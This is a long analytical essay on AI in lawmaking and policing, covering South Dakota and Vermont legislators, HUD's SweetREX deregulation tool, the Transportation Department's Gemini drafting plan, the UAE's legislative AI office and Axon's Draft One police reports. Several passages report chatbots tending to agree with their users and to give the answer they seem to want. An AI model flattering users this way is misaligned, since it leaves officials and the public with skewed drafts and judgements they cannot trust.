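State legislators often have nobody to write or check a bill for them. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) cites a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures in which 44 per cent of state legislative staff used AI at work in 2025, up from 20 per cent in 2024. The figures cover any use at work, so the share who draft bills with AI is probably lower.

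South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff in the country, about 60 people. *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern* (Hult, 2026) describes how South Dakota legislators use Grok, xAI's chatbot. Representative Kent Roe runs all his drafts through it. He helped a colleague, John Hughes, use it to fit a property tax proposal into the state's existing tax system, and Hughes told a committee he was "astounded" by the result. The committee rejected the bill the same morning. Representative Scott Odenbach said he had asked Grok for first drafts of bills but couldn't remember which ones, so nobody can identify those bills for closer review.

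Roe checks Grok by asking it the same question ten times and trusting the answer if about nine of the replies are similar. This is a reasonable way to catch random errors, but it can't catch a choice that the model makes every time. If Grok put a 30-day deadline in all ten drafts, Roe's test would make the deadline look more reliable.

South Dakota also has a safeguard that Congress lacks. Legal experts at the Legislative Research Council must review every bill before it goes on the session's list. John McCullough, who heads the council, doubts that AI can reliably find conflicts between a bill and existing law. He once asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative issue, and it cited a South Dakota law that does not exist. When he objected, it attributed the law to North Dakota, which had no such law either. The council's lawyers may well catch errors like this, but a few dozen people can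 review only a limited number of bills, and a chatbot lets every legislator submit more.

### Monique Priestley's experience in Vermont

The case for AI drafting is strongest where legislators would otherwise have no help. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives, points out that legislators there have neither offices nor paid staff. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue reports that Priestley uses language models to do research, write early drafts, summarize long bills for colleagues and suggest changes to particular provisions.

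AI research helped determine which law Priestley used as a model for one of her own bills. She chose the subject herself, then used AI tools to examine how other states protect the personal data they hold. The results drew her attention to an information practices law. She asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had been involved, and then introduced a bill based on California's. She says she always runs her work by another person. Clyde Vanel's office in New York, by contrast, asked an AI agent to find the subject as well.

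Priestley also told The Economist that she uses AI to check lobbyists' claims during committee hearings and has "caught lobbyists in lies". Otherwise, a legislator without staff has to rely on witnesses to explain the bills they are promoting, as Jerry Sonnenberg did with the asbestos bill in Colorado. A chatbot may be wrong, and a legislator who trusts it could accuse an honest witness. But it gives her information that the lobbyist did not supply, in time to ask about it during the hearing.

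Priestley also warns that lobbyists can use the same tools to write amendments and hand them directly to a committee's chair. If the chair accepts the language without sending it to legislative counsel, she says, text could pass that "has never been reviewed by a lawyer". She had heard this concern from policy staff but knew of no case in which it had happened. Lobbyists gave legislators ready-made text long before chatbots, but a lawyer had often written it. A chair can no longer assume that a lawyer wrote a professional-looking amendment.

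Priestley also worries that chatbots tend to agree with their users, because legislators often want support for something they have already decided to propose. A chatbot may then strengthen the legislator's existing view instead of changing it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that models trained on existing laws may make new laws more like old ones. He does not think this is a reason to panic. Interns aged about 20 already write a lot of legislation, he said, and AI might do better than some of them. More senior staff then vet the drafts, at least in legislatures that have them.

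### Drafting tools made for governments

Companies now sell AI tools built for legal drafting. Vulcan Technologies, founded in 2025, says its system searches federal, state and municipal law and generates proposed statutes or regulations with supporting citations. Such citations might have helped Rosário trace the source of the deadline in his ordinance. Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered state agencies to use Vulcan's technology to find regulations to cut.

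McQue, writing for Transformer, reported that the US Department of Education was also using Vulcan's tools and that a South Carolina group campaigning for less regulation had discussed using them. In a comment below the article, a person who identified himself as Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, denied that the company worked with either. He also said Transformer had never contacted Vulcan, though according to the article the company did not respond to requests for comment. FiscalNote, which sells a rival product called PolicyNote, says it has clients in all three branches of the federal government but hasn't disclosed which bodies use PolicyNote. The product helps with drafting and forecasts whether bills will pass, so a low forecast could lead a legislator to drop an idea before any colleague has seen it.

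Some legislators have built their own tool. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with the help of its "Byrd Bot", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The bot searches documents and generates legislation that complies with the Byrd Rule, under which a provision must affect the budget to pass the Senate by a simple majority through reconciliation. Human experts also screen proposals for compliance, and they often disagree about borderline cases. If the bot wrongly rules out a proposal, members who see only the finished plan won't know there was a proposal to debate.

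## AI-drafted regulations in the United States and the Emirates' AI law office

Legislatures leave many details to government agencies. Congress might require trucks to have safe brakes, for example, and let the Department of Transportation decide what counts as safe. The department would then issue a regulation, which binds truck owners much as a law does, although no legislator has voted on it. Agencies also have to publish their reasons for a regulation, often at great length, and language models are good at writing long explanations quickly.

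### How US agencies write regulations

The usual procedure, called rulemaking, comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

| Step | What happens | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Agency staff write the regulatory text, the words that would become binding | Almost everything, until they have a draft |
| Preamble | Staff explain the problem, the evidence, their legal authority and the alternatives | Mainly the alternatives that the preamble mentions |
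| White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important rules and can ask for changes | The details of a finished text |
| Comments | The agency publishes the proposal and anyone may respond | Mostly the points the proposal raises |
| Final rule | The agency answers significant comments, revises the text and publishes it, often after a second White House review | Changes that the public could have expected from the proposal |
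| Court review | People whom the rule harms can sue | Whether the rule stands, since judges do not rewrite it |

The draft fixes most of the options in the first two steps. Suppose the Department of Transportation proposes requiring trucks to be able to stop within 250 feet, and the preamble compares this with 300 feet. Truck makers and safety groups will mostly argue about those two distances. The law also makes a draft harder to revise once the agency has published it. If someone persuades the department to require automatic braking instead, it will usually have to publish a new proposal and take comments again, because the public had no fair chance to comment on that idea.

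Public comments may come too late to change a rule even slightly. Jones and Ünel observe in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that agencies essentially settle a rule before they take comments. Businesses and interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit.

To repeal a regulation, an agency generally has to write a new one, which typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025). An agency can move faster with an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately and is opened to comment afterward, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains. It can also use a direct final rule, which skips the proposal and takes effect unless someone objects. In both cases, the public first sees the draft when it is already law or about to become law.

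### SweetREX at the housing department

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led, built an AI tool to find federal regulations to repeal. It presented the tool to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) as SweetREX, an "AI solution for regulation extermination". The name comes from Christopher Sweet, an undergraduate with no government experience who ran the project at HUD.

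Commentators often repeat two claims from a DOGE presentation dated 1 July 2025: that SweetREX reviewed more than 1,000 HUD regulations, and that it wrote all of the deregulations at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Washington Post's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations* describes the presentation. According to the presentation, the tool completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. Three HUD employees and other documents confirmed that an AI tool had reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations there, and perhaps more than 1,000. The claim about the consumer bureau seems to rest only on the presentation, which DOGE was using to promote the tool.

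There is better evidence that staff had to justify disagreeing with the AI. Wired's *DOGE Put a College Student in Charge of Using AI to Rewrite* first reported this, citing anonymous HUD sources. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, later confirmed it by obtaining the written instructions through a public records request.

These records, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), also show how the tool works. DOGE gave a language model more than 8,000 words of prompts, along with each section of the regulations and the statutes that authorise it. The model filled in a spreadsheet with one row per section, stating whether a statute required the section and which parts to delete. HUD's policy staff and lawyers then added their responses to the spreadsheet. When they uploaded it, the tool would write a proposed rule and a direct final rule, including the preamble. After the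 public commented, it would group the comments by argument, let the lawyers choose which arguments to include, and write the final rule within minutes.

Three of the tool's nine criteria for deleting a section called for policy judgements rather than legal ones, such as whether a regulation's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits. The inputs that DOGE listed for the model were legal documents, which wouldn't show how many tenants a rule protects or what it costs a landlord. If that list is complete, the model made these judgements without being given that information. A section could also be marked for deletion because it went beyond the statute or because it only restated it, so the safest sections were those that added some detail but not too much.

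#### Deletion as the default

DOGE told HUD's reviewers that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". How much the reviewers had to write depended on which way they disagreed.

| AI's finding | Reviewer's response | Explanation the reviewer must write |
|---|---|---|
| No statute requires the section | Delete it, as proposed | None |
| No statute requires the section | Keep it | Three or four sentences on why it is essential |
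| A statute requires the section | Keep it | None, but the reviewer must look for clauses to delete |
| A statute requires the section | Delete it | About one sentence |

Suppose a reviewer is willing to write at most two sentences to keep or delete a section. If the AI has marked the section for deletion and she wants to keep it, she would have to write three sentences, so she lets it go. If the AI has marked it as required and she wants to delete it, she only has to write one, so she deletes it.

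In Romer and Rosenthal's model, rejecting a proposal takes no effort. Here the regulation in force is the legal status quo, but the default in the spreadsheet is deletion, so a reviewer has to do the work of revising the draft just to keep the current rule in it.

If HUD's staff wanted to keep 300 sections that the AI had marked for deletion, they would have to write at least 900 sentences, at least three for each section, while agreeing with all 300 deletions would require none. Completing 1,083 decisions in two weeks means making more than 100 every working day. The AI's mistakes would also tend to go uncorrected, and TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law, still tasked with deleting half of US* reports that it did misread law.

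The spreadsheet also limited reviewers' options. They could keep a section or delete all or part of it, and make small edits to tidy up after a deletion. If they thought a regulation needed rewriting, they could mark it for a separate process, but only "as a last resort". A HUD lawyer who knew how to make a burdensome inspection rule cheaper without losing its benefits could not ordinarily propose that in the spreadsheet.

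Most of this influence belonged to DOGE, not to the language model. People at DOGE chose the criteria, wrote the prompts and decided who had to explain what. Junior lawyers filling in a spreadsheet under the same instructions would have shown the same bias towards deletion. The model made it possible to apply the instructions to every regulation at once. It may also have added its own bias, because language models tend to give users the answer they seem to want. A person familiar with the records raised this concern in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*.

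In DOGE's defence, an elected president had ordered agencies to cut regulations, and officials may reasonably put the burden of proof on those who want to keep them. DOGE also told staff that they had full control over which regulations stayed. One HUD employee told Wired that having AI recommend revisions sounded crazy, but appreciated how much the project relied on "real people to confirm and make changes".

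DOGE's time estimates make that control look weak. One slide estimates that an average section takes 30 hours of legal work without AI and 1.2 hours with it. The 1.2 hours include 12 minutes to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments, or less than a hundredth of a second each. At that speed, lawyers can choose among the arguments that the tool has grouped, but they can't check whether it missed any. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that reviewing comments often took weeks even for rules the department was rushing, so the 30-hour estimate seems unrealistic too.

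### The Transportation Department's Gemini plan

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of how Google's Gemini could write regulations. ProPublica reconstructed the event from documents and interviews with six staffers. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and staff could do the rest. He asked the audience for a topic and entered some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staffer recalled that it lacked the regulatory text, the part that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations and be legally binding.

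Preambles are usually much longer than the rules they explain, so Gemini could write 90 per cent of the words and leave every binding provision to the staff. That would be fairly safe if staff decided on the rule first, but in the demonstration the preamble came before the rule. If Gemini writes in the preamble that tired drivers cause most truck accidents, staff will probably write a matching rule on working hours, even if the evidence would have supported a rule on brakes.

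The presenter reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". But the preamble is where the agency has to show why it chose one option over the others, and judges rely on it when someone sues.

At a meeting in January 2026, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. He wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea. A team with only one rule to write would have almost all of that time for checking, but Zerzan also wanted many rules. According to meeting notes, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

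Staff told ProPublica that rulemaking requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could injure or kill people. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The comparison underrates current models, which know far more transport law than any intern, but a supervisor would at least expect to check all of an intern's work.

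It is unclear how much of the plan was real. One staffer said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was unpublished at the time. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" and the first agency fully able to draft rules with AI. ProPublica asked four senior technology officials in the administration about this. None knew of a plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies, and two doubted the department's claim to lead. "I think it's very much a marketing thing," one said.

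In an earlier test, *AI-Generated Regulations* (Raso, 2025) compared an AI-drafted final rule with one that the same department had written. It found the AI's draft cursory, though the AI's summaries of comments were more promising. Models have improved so much since then that their drafts are probably no longer as thin. The more important finding for agenda-setting power is that the model's policy recommendations seemed to depend too much on how many commenters supported a position, and too little on their evidence. Rulemaking isn't a vote, and a trade association can now generate thousands of comments with a chatbot. If newer models have the same flaw, whoever sends the most comments could influence the draft without making a good argument.

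### Published rules and lawsuits

It isn't clear whether any US agency has published an AI-drafted regulation. The closest known case is a final rule in which the Department of Veterans Affairs implied that it had used AI but declined to disclose how, according to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. The department could have used it for anything from sorting comments to writing the whole preamble. FedScoop's source could not tell from HUD's records or the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, whether HUD had written or repealed anything on SweetREX's advice. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool.

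DOGE's larger plan to eliminate about 100,000 of some 200,000 federal regulations by January 2026 seems to have stalled. The White House had not received the large number of proposals expected when Ascher and Lewis reviewed the plan in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*.

Agencies are more open about using AI to process public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether a commenter supports or opposes a proposal, and that the Transportation Department uses it to sort comments. The Treasury has reported a tool that can pick regulations to repeal and draft the repeal documents.

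Former officials warned in Lee's August 2026 report that courts might overturn rules made with AI, but the known lawsuits are about secrecy. Student Defense (2025) sued the Department of Education after the department allegedly used AI to review and answer public comments. Democracy Forward sued HUD and three other agencies for records on the use of AI in repealing regulations. Neither group asked a court to strike down a regulation because AI had drafted it.

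One reason may be that opponents don't know which regulations to challenge. HUD withheld more than 100 documents from Democracy Forward and argued that AI prompts are part of its confidential deliberations, according to Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The exemption HUD cited protects frank discussion among staff. A prompt can contain such discussion, but it can also be an instruction used to choose which regulations to delete.

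### The duty to give reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside a regulation that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The Transportation Department had repealed a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags in cars because it doubted that the belts would help. The Court objected that the department had not considered requiring airbags alone.

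Under *State Farm*, an agency can therefore lose in court because it never discussed an obvious alternative, even if everything it published is true. SweetREX's spreadsheet made this mistake more likely by offering staff a choice between keeping and deleting, with rewriting as a last resort. But courts can only step in if someone notices the missing alternative and has the money to sue, and they will not fault an agency for overlooking an idea that nobody thought of.

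#### The case against machine-written reasons

The agency must also disclose the reasons it acted on. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's choice has given up its duty to deliberate. They cite DOGE's plan to give a human 12 minutes to review an AI-generated proposal. An agency that uses a mathematical model to support a rule must already explain the model's assumptions and defend its methods. They think an agency that uses a language model should likewise have to explain how it chose the model, prompted it and checked the results.

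Suppose a HUD official accepts SweetREX's recommendation to delete a section and never reads the explanation in the next column. The instructions require the official to write something only if the AI's reason is wrong. The tool then writes a preamble that gives several reasons for the deletion, and the department publishes it. The reasons may be sound, but no one at HUD had them in mind when the department decided. As Jones and Ünel point out, they may not explain the model's recommendation either.

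Bridget Dooling, a law professor who used to work in the White House office that reviews regulations, argues in *Ghostwriting the Government* (2025) that ghostwriting can violate an official's duty to reason, because people think by writing. On this view, having a "human in the loop" read and approve the text is not enough. According to another post on Notice & Comment, an official who has to write out the defence of a rule may notice that it is weak and change her mind, and is less likely to do so if a model writes even the first draft.

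The same post mentions a theory that agencies become attached to their proposals because they have put so much work into them. Drafting with AI could weaken this attachment. An official who has spent 20 minutes on a proposal loses less work by abandoning it than one who has spent two years, although she may also understand it less well.

#### The reply from ordinary practice

Agencies have long relied on text that the responsible official did not write. The law professor Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. Agencies still hire contractors to read and summarise comments. The secretary who signs a rule rarely writes its preamble, which is mostly the work of staff.

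Jones and Ünel add that nothing in the Act forbids an agency from using computers to gather evidence or recommend policies. If the agency weighs the evidence, answers the main comments and explains its reasoning coherently in the published rule, they think a court is unlikely to ask how it used AI. If it doesn't, the court will strike the rule down whether or not AI wrote it. But they warn that a judge who already distrusts an agency's reasons may trust them even less after learning that AI produced them.

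The point about contractors does not rebut Dooling, since she thinks agencies should not outsource preambles to them either. Her list in a post on Notice & Comment reads "not stakeholders, not contractors, not machines". But her argument needs an explanation of why a secretary may sign what junior staff wrote. The best one is probably that the staff belong to the agency, did the thinking as they wrote, and can tell the secretary about the options they rejected. If a machine wrote the draft, perhaps nobody in the agency has done that thinking.

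Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, accepts the comparison of language models to junior staff and uses it to argue for limits on their use. A manager can delegate work to a fallible subordinate but has to review it properly. Agencies should therefore generate no more text than their staff can evaluate, and should not use a model where checking the answer takes as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision but would struggle to check a claim that it fits all relevant decisions.

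By this standard, SweetREX's central question was a poor one to delegate. A lawyer can confirm that a statute requires a section by reading that statute alone, but confirming that no statute requires it means searching every statute that might. The tool therefore required the least explanation for the answer that was hardest to check, that no statute required the section.

Jones and Ünel are probably right about how courts will treat a well-explained rule, because judges are reluctant to question officials about their thinking. Court review would then catch bad explanations but do little about good explanations for choices that nobody in the agency made. Jones and Ünel suggest that an agency would be in a stronger position if the model offered three standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and the agency chose one. This would make at least one choice explicit, though the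 model would still select which three standards the agency saw.

A federal appeals court has said that an agency may violate its duty to consider public comments if it relies on "severely skewed" staff summaries of them. A model instructed to defend a repeal might produce such summaries without anybody intending it. Ascher and Lewis note that a good comment can persuade even a stubborn official, while a prompt could make a model incapable of conceding the point.

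### Buying a model without knowing how it was trained

SweetREX runs mainly on Gemini, so HUD relied on a commercial model whose training it did not control. In *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue that the usual way of buying such models makes it very hard for agencies to justify using them in rulemaking. If a model's output is influenced by something the law bars agencies from considering, such as racial stereotypes in its training data, the agency has in effect considered it too and cannot know that it has.

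The US government buys most AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its general purchasing rules. Part 12 covers commercial products and derives from a 1994 law meant to make the government buy more like a business. Agencies must use commercial products where suitable ones exist, and sellers do not have to give the government more rights than other customers get. An agency can ask a developer about its training data, but the developer can refuse.

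Attempts to add conditions have had limited effect. The Biden and Trump White Houses issued memoranda on what agencies should seek when they buy AI, but these bind contractors only if an agency gets the terms into a contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a clause that would bind contractors directly. Technology companies objected that it was too vague and threatened their intellectual property. Goodwin and Salem propose that agencies instead buy AI for rulemaking under Part 15, which takes longer but lets agencies negotiate terms on training and audits.

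Goodwin and Salem go too far in concluding that agencies generally can't buy a model under Part 12 and also comply with the Administrative Procedure Act. No court has required an agency to disclose a language model's training data, and they themselves appeal to the "spirit" of the Act. A list of training data would also explain little about a particular draft. Knowing that Gemini was trained on millions of web pages would not show why it proposed deleting a rule on housing inspections. The 8,000 words of prompts, which the government already has, might show that.

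Information about training would be more useful where the developer has a stake in the rule. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, and the Transportation Department regulates the safety of self-driving cars. There is no evidence that Gemini favours Waymo. But if the department asked Gemini to draft a rule on self-driving cars, it would want to know whether Google had trained the model on how to discuss them. The department could also test this itself, without waiting for a new contract, by asking several companies' models to draft the same rule and comparing the results.

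### The Emirates' Regulatory Intelligence Office

The United Arab Emirates has announced a more ambitious project than either American one. On 14 April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to build an AI system covering all of the country's laws. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, said in the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet* that the system would connect federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. It would track the effects of laws and regularly propose changes to them. The government hopes to cut the time it takes to make a law by up to 70 per cent, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE Cabinet approves AI-powered legislative system* (2025).

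Such a system would help choose the subjects of new laws as well as write them. Clyde Vanel's office asked an AI agent for one gap in the law, whereas the Emirati system would constantly look for possible changes and send them to a government that can enact them. Whoever decides which effects the system measures will influence which laws come up for revision. If it tracks how long companies wait for permits but not how often employers withhold migrant workers' wages, it will suggest many changes to permit rules and few to labour law.

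Much less is known about what the government has built. In May 2025 it briefed more than 120 leaders from federal and local bodies on the system, according to the UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). The briefing shows some preparation, but it is unclear whether the AI has since proposed a change that became law. The 70 per cent is a target, and the announcement does not specify how much of the saving would come from faster drafting and how much from less consultation.

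Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, have argued that the system will serve the people who already rule the country. This seems likely, because the office belongs to the Cabinet's secretariat and the Emirates are a federation of monarchies whose national council mainly advises on laws. The rulers can choose what the system looks for and ignore any proposal they dislike. American agencies at least have to publish most proposals, answer comments and defend their reasons in court.

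The rulers could still lose some influence to the system, since a steady supply of plausible amendments would leave many details to the model, though mostly ones the rulers don't care about. On the matters they do care about, they now depend on officials and lawyers to turn their wishes into law, who can object, delay or suggest something milder. A system that writes whatever law the rulers ask for would make them less dependent on these officials and lawyers.

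## AI-drafted police reports and explanatory notes

The people who decide whether to charge, set bail or convict often start from the police report. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, argues that police reports shape decisions about probable cause, pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. They are often the only official account of an incident, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024).

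Suppose an officer takes hold of a man's arm, and the man shouts, says his shoulder is injured, and pulls away. The officer could write that the man "became aggressive and resisted", or that he "cried out and pulled his arm back" after the officer grabbed it. A prosecutor who reads the first version is more likely to consider a charge of resisting arrest. If the report also leaves out what the man said about his shoulder, she may never think to ask why he pulled away.

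In principle, she could watch the body-camera video. But *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) describes a year-long trial in London in which 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of footage and reported that prosecutors often could not view it.

### How Draft One writes a report

Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers, launched an AI tool called Draft One in April 2024. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a report. The table is based on the May 2026 edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026).

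| Step | What Draft One does | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Transcribes the audio within about five minutes of the end of the recording | Chooses one or more recordings |
| Type of incident | Suggests a suitable length | Enters the kind of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length of about 200 to 800 words |
| Extra details | Suggests facts to add, based on the transcript | Types or dictates them, or skips this step |
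| Draft | Writes the narrative and marks some gaps with "[INSERT]" | Accepts or discards the draft |
| Review | Blocks the report if an "[INSERT]" remains | Fills or deletes the gaps, edits the text, and types their name under a statement |

In the standard statement, the officer confirms that they have reviewed the report and believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported ...".

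The March 2026 edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* describes other checks that departments can turn on. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network was "a group of highly trained squirrels", and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another requires the officer to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words, though moving words around counts as changing them. These checks make it harder to submit a draft without opening it, but an officer can remove an absurd sentence without considering whether "resisted" is the right word.

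By default, Draft One doesn't write reports on felonies or arrests, though a department can allow both. This default limits the tool to less serious cases, where a wrong word usually does less harm. Those cases may also get less scrutiny.

### What the audio leaves out

Draft One does not use the video. If a man silently raises his hands while an officer shouts "Stop resisting!", the transcript will include the accusation but not the raised hands that contradict it. The officer can add them to the report, but only if the officer remembers them and wants to include them.

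Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and decide, and to repeat what people tell them, because the camera picks up the wearer's voice best. This should make drafts more complete. But the draft then includes the officer's description of a scene and not the other person's gestures, so the officer starts to shape the report before the AI writes anything.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asks whether a model might treat "yeah", said only to show that the speaker is listening, as agreement or even a confession. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that transcription gets worse in chaotic situations. The exact words often matter most in those incidents.

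Adding video would help, but it would not yet solve the problem. Mustafa and Husain tested four systems that analyse both sound and pictures on 27 British police recordings, 118 minutes long in all. The best system overall attributed 27.7 per cent of utterances to the wrong speaker, and the footage did not support 13.6 per cent of the events that the system reported. The set was deliberately hard, with many recordings of severe incidents that news outlets had edited, so error rates on routine footage may be lower. But a report that attributes a threat to the wrong person could do a lot of damage.

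An AI draft can also contain details the officer does not remember. An Oklahoma City sergeant told the Associated Press that his draft, which took eight seconds, was "100% accurate" and included another officer's mention of the colour of a getaway car, which he did not remember hearing (Fortune, 2024). The detail was useful, but it came from the recording, whereas Axon's statement asks officers to confirm their own recollection.

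### Writing time in Manchester, New Hampshire

Axon's publicity quoted an officer whose department had found that Draft One cut the time spent on reports by 82 per cent. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in the police department of Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then compared 755 reports. They measured the time between an officer opening a new report and submitting it.

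They found no significant difference. The average report took 111 minutes without AI and about 30 minutes less with it, but a few extremely long reports made this estimate so uncertain that it is nearly useless. In a more informative analysis that reduces their influence, the AI group was about 2 per cent faster, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 20 per cent faster to 20 per cent slower.

That rules out an 82 per cent cut in the time for a whole report, but not a large cut in the time for the narrative, because officers also have to enter data about every witness, suspect and piece of property. If a report takes 50 minutes and the narrative takes 10 of them, cutting the narrative time by 82 per cent would save about 8 minutes, or 16 per cent of the total, which this trial could easily have missed. Adams and colleagues also point out that many officers already used templates for common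 incidents, so there may have been less writing to save.

The finding comes from one department and a 2024 model. According to the ACLU, *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident in a trial in Hertfordshire, England. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams said that about half of the Manchester officers who used Draft One thought it had saved them time.

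The trial did not measure how much of the AI's text the officers kept, which matters more for agenda-setting power. They may have used the time they saved on writing to check the draft closely, or they may have skimmed it and spent that time on data entry.

### Supervisors and accuracy

A sergeant usually has to approve a report. In a later experiment, Adams et al. gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 experienced supervisors without telling them which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, Draft One had helped write 20 of the reports. The supervisors did no better than a coin flip at identifying them.

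The reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, and tended to rate them as less complete. Despite these lower ratings, they approved about 22 per cent of reports whether or not AI had helped, and sent most reports back.

The result on accuracy is suggestive but not strong. Its p-value was 0.038, but the researchers tested six aspects of quality, so one such result could be due to chance. Adams et al. treat the fact that all six estimates were unfavourable to AI as further evidence, but the six results are not independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several aspects. The supervisors had not witnessed the incidents, so they could judge only whether a report seemed accurate.

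Their failure to recognise AI text makes only a limited difference, because a supervisor who knew that Draft One had written a report would still have to watch the video to learn that a man had raised his hands.

### The officer as a witness

An officer reviewing an AI-drafted report was present at the events it describes, and can often remember details such as whether a man shouted before or after someone grabbed his arm. Porto Alegre's councillors lacked this advantage, and Rosário had no way to know where his 30-day deadline came from.

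That memory may be weaker if the officer did not write the report. Adams, a former police officer, shares Dooling's view that people think by writing. He argues that officers who only review a text will very likely remember less when they testify a year later. He suggests that officers start with their own notes or dictation, let the AI turn these into a draft, and then edit every sentence. Ward Hussey's practice of settling a tax policy before writing the bill had a similar advantage, because the person responsible had to think before seeing finished text.

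Errors in a draft might also change what the officer remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained errors. Those who read the errors remembered the incident less accurately, and the errors also influenced how they perceived it. Asking people to look for errors or showing them body-camera footage largely prevented this.

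The experiment suggests that officers should watch the footage before they sign, although its participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who lived through it should have a stronger memory. Axon's software makes this easy by displaying the recording next to the draft. But departments can also create roles that can generate reports from transcripts without being able to view the footage, and new roles have this restriction by default.

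Some officers sign reports that describe events they did not see. Axon advertises that one draft can combine transcripts from several officers' cameras, and the officer who signs it has no memory of the events only a colleague saw to check the draft against.

### The missing first drafts

In July 2025 the EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version. The officer copied the text into the police department's system, and the draft disappeared when the browser window closed. The logs showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words the AI had written.

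Axon deliberately did not store the original draft. One of its product managers told a panel that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version. The comparison is weak because the officer writes every draft in a word processor, while Axon's software generates the first draft in Draft One. If a report contains a false statement, it matters whether the officer wrote it or failed to remove it.

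Some departments couldn't list the reports that AI had helped write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told the EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required officers to mention Draft One in the text, so it was able to find more than 3,000 from about four months.

### California's SB 524

California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires police to keep the first draft of AI-drafted reports. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill. Kate Chatfield, the association's director, said in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often become "the default truth".

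Every page of an AI-assisted report must name the program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence," according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). The officer must sign the report to verify it. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and record who used the AI and which footage the AI used.

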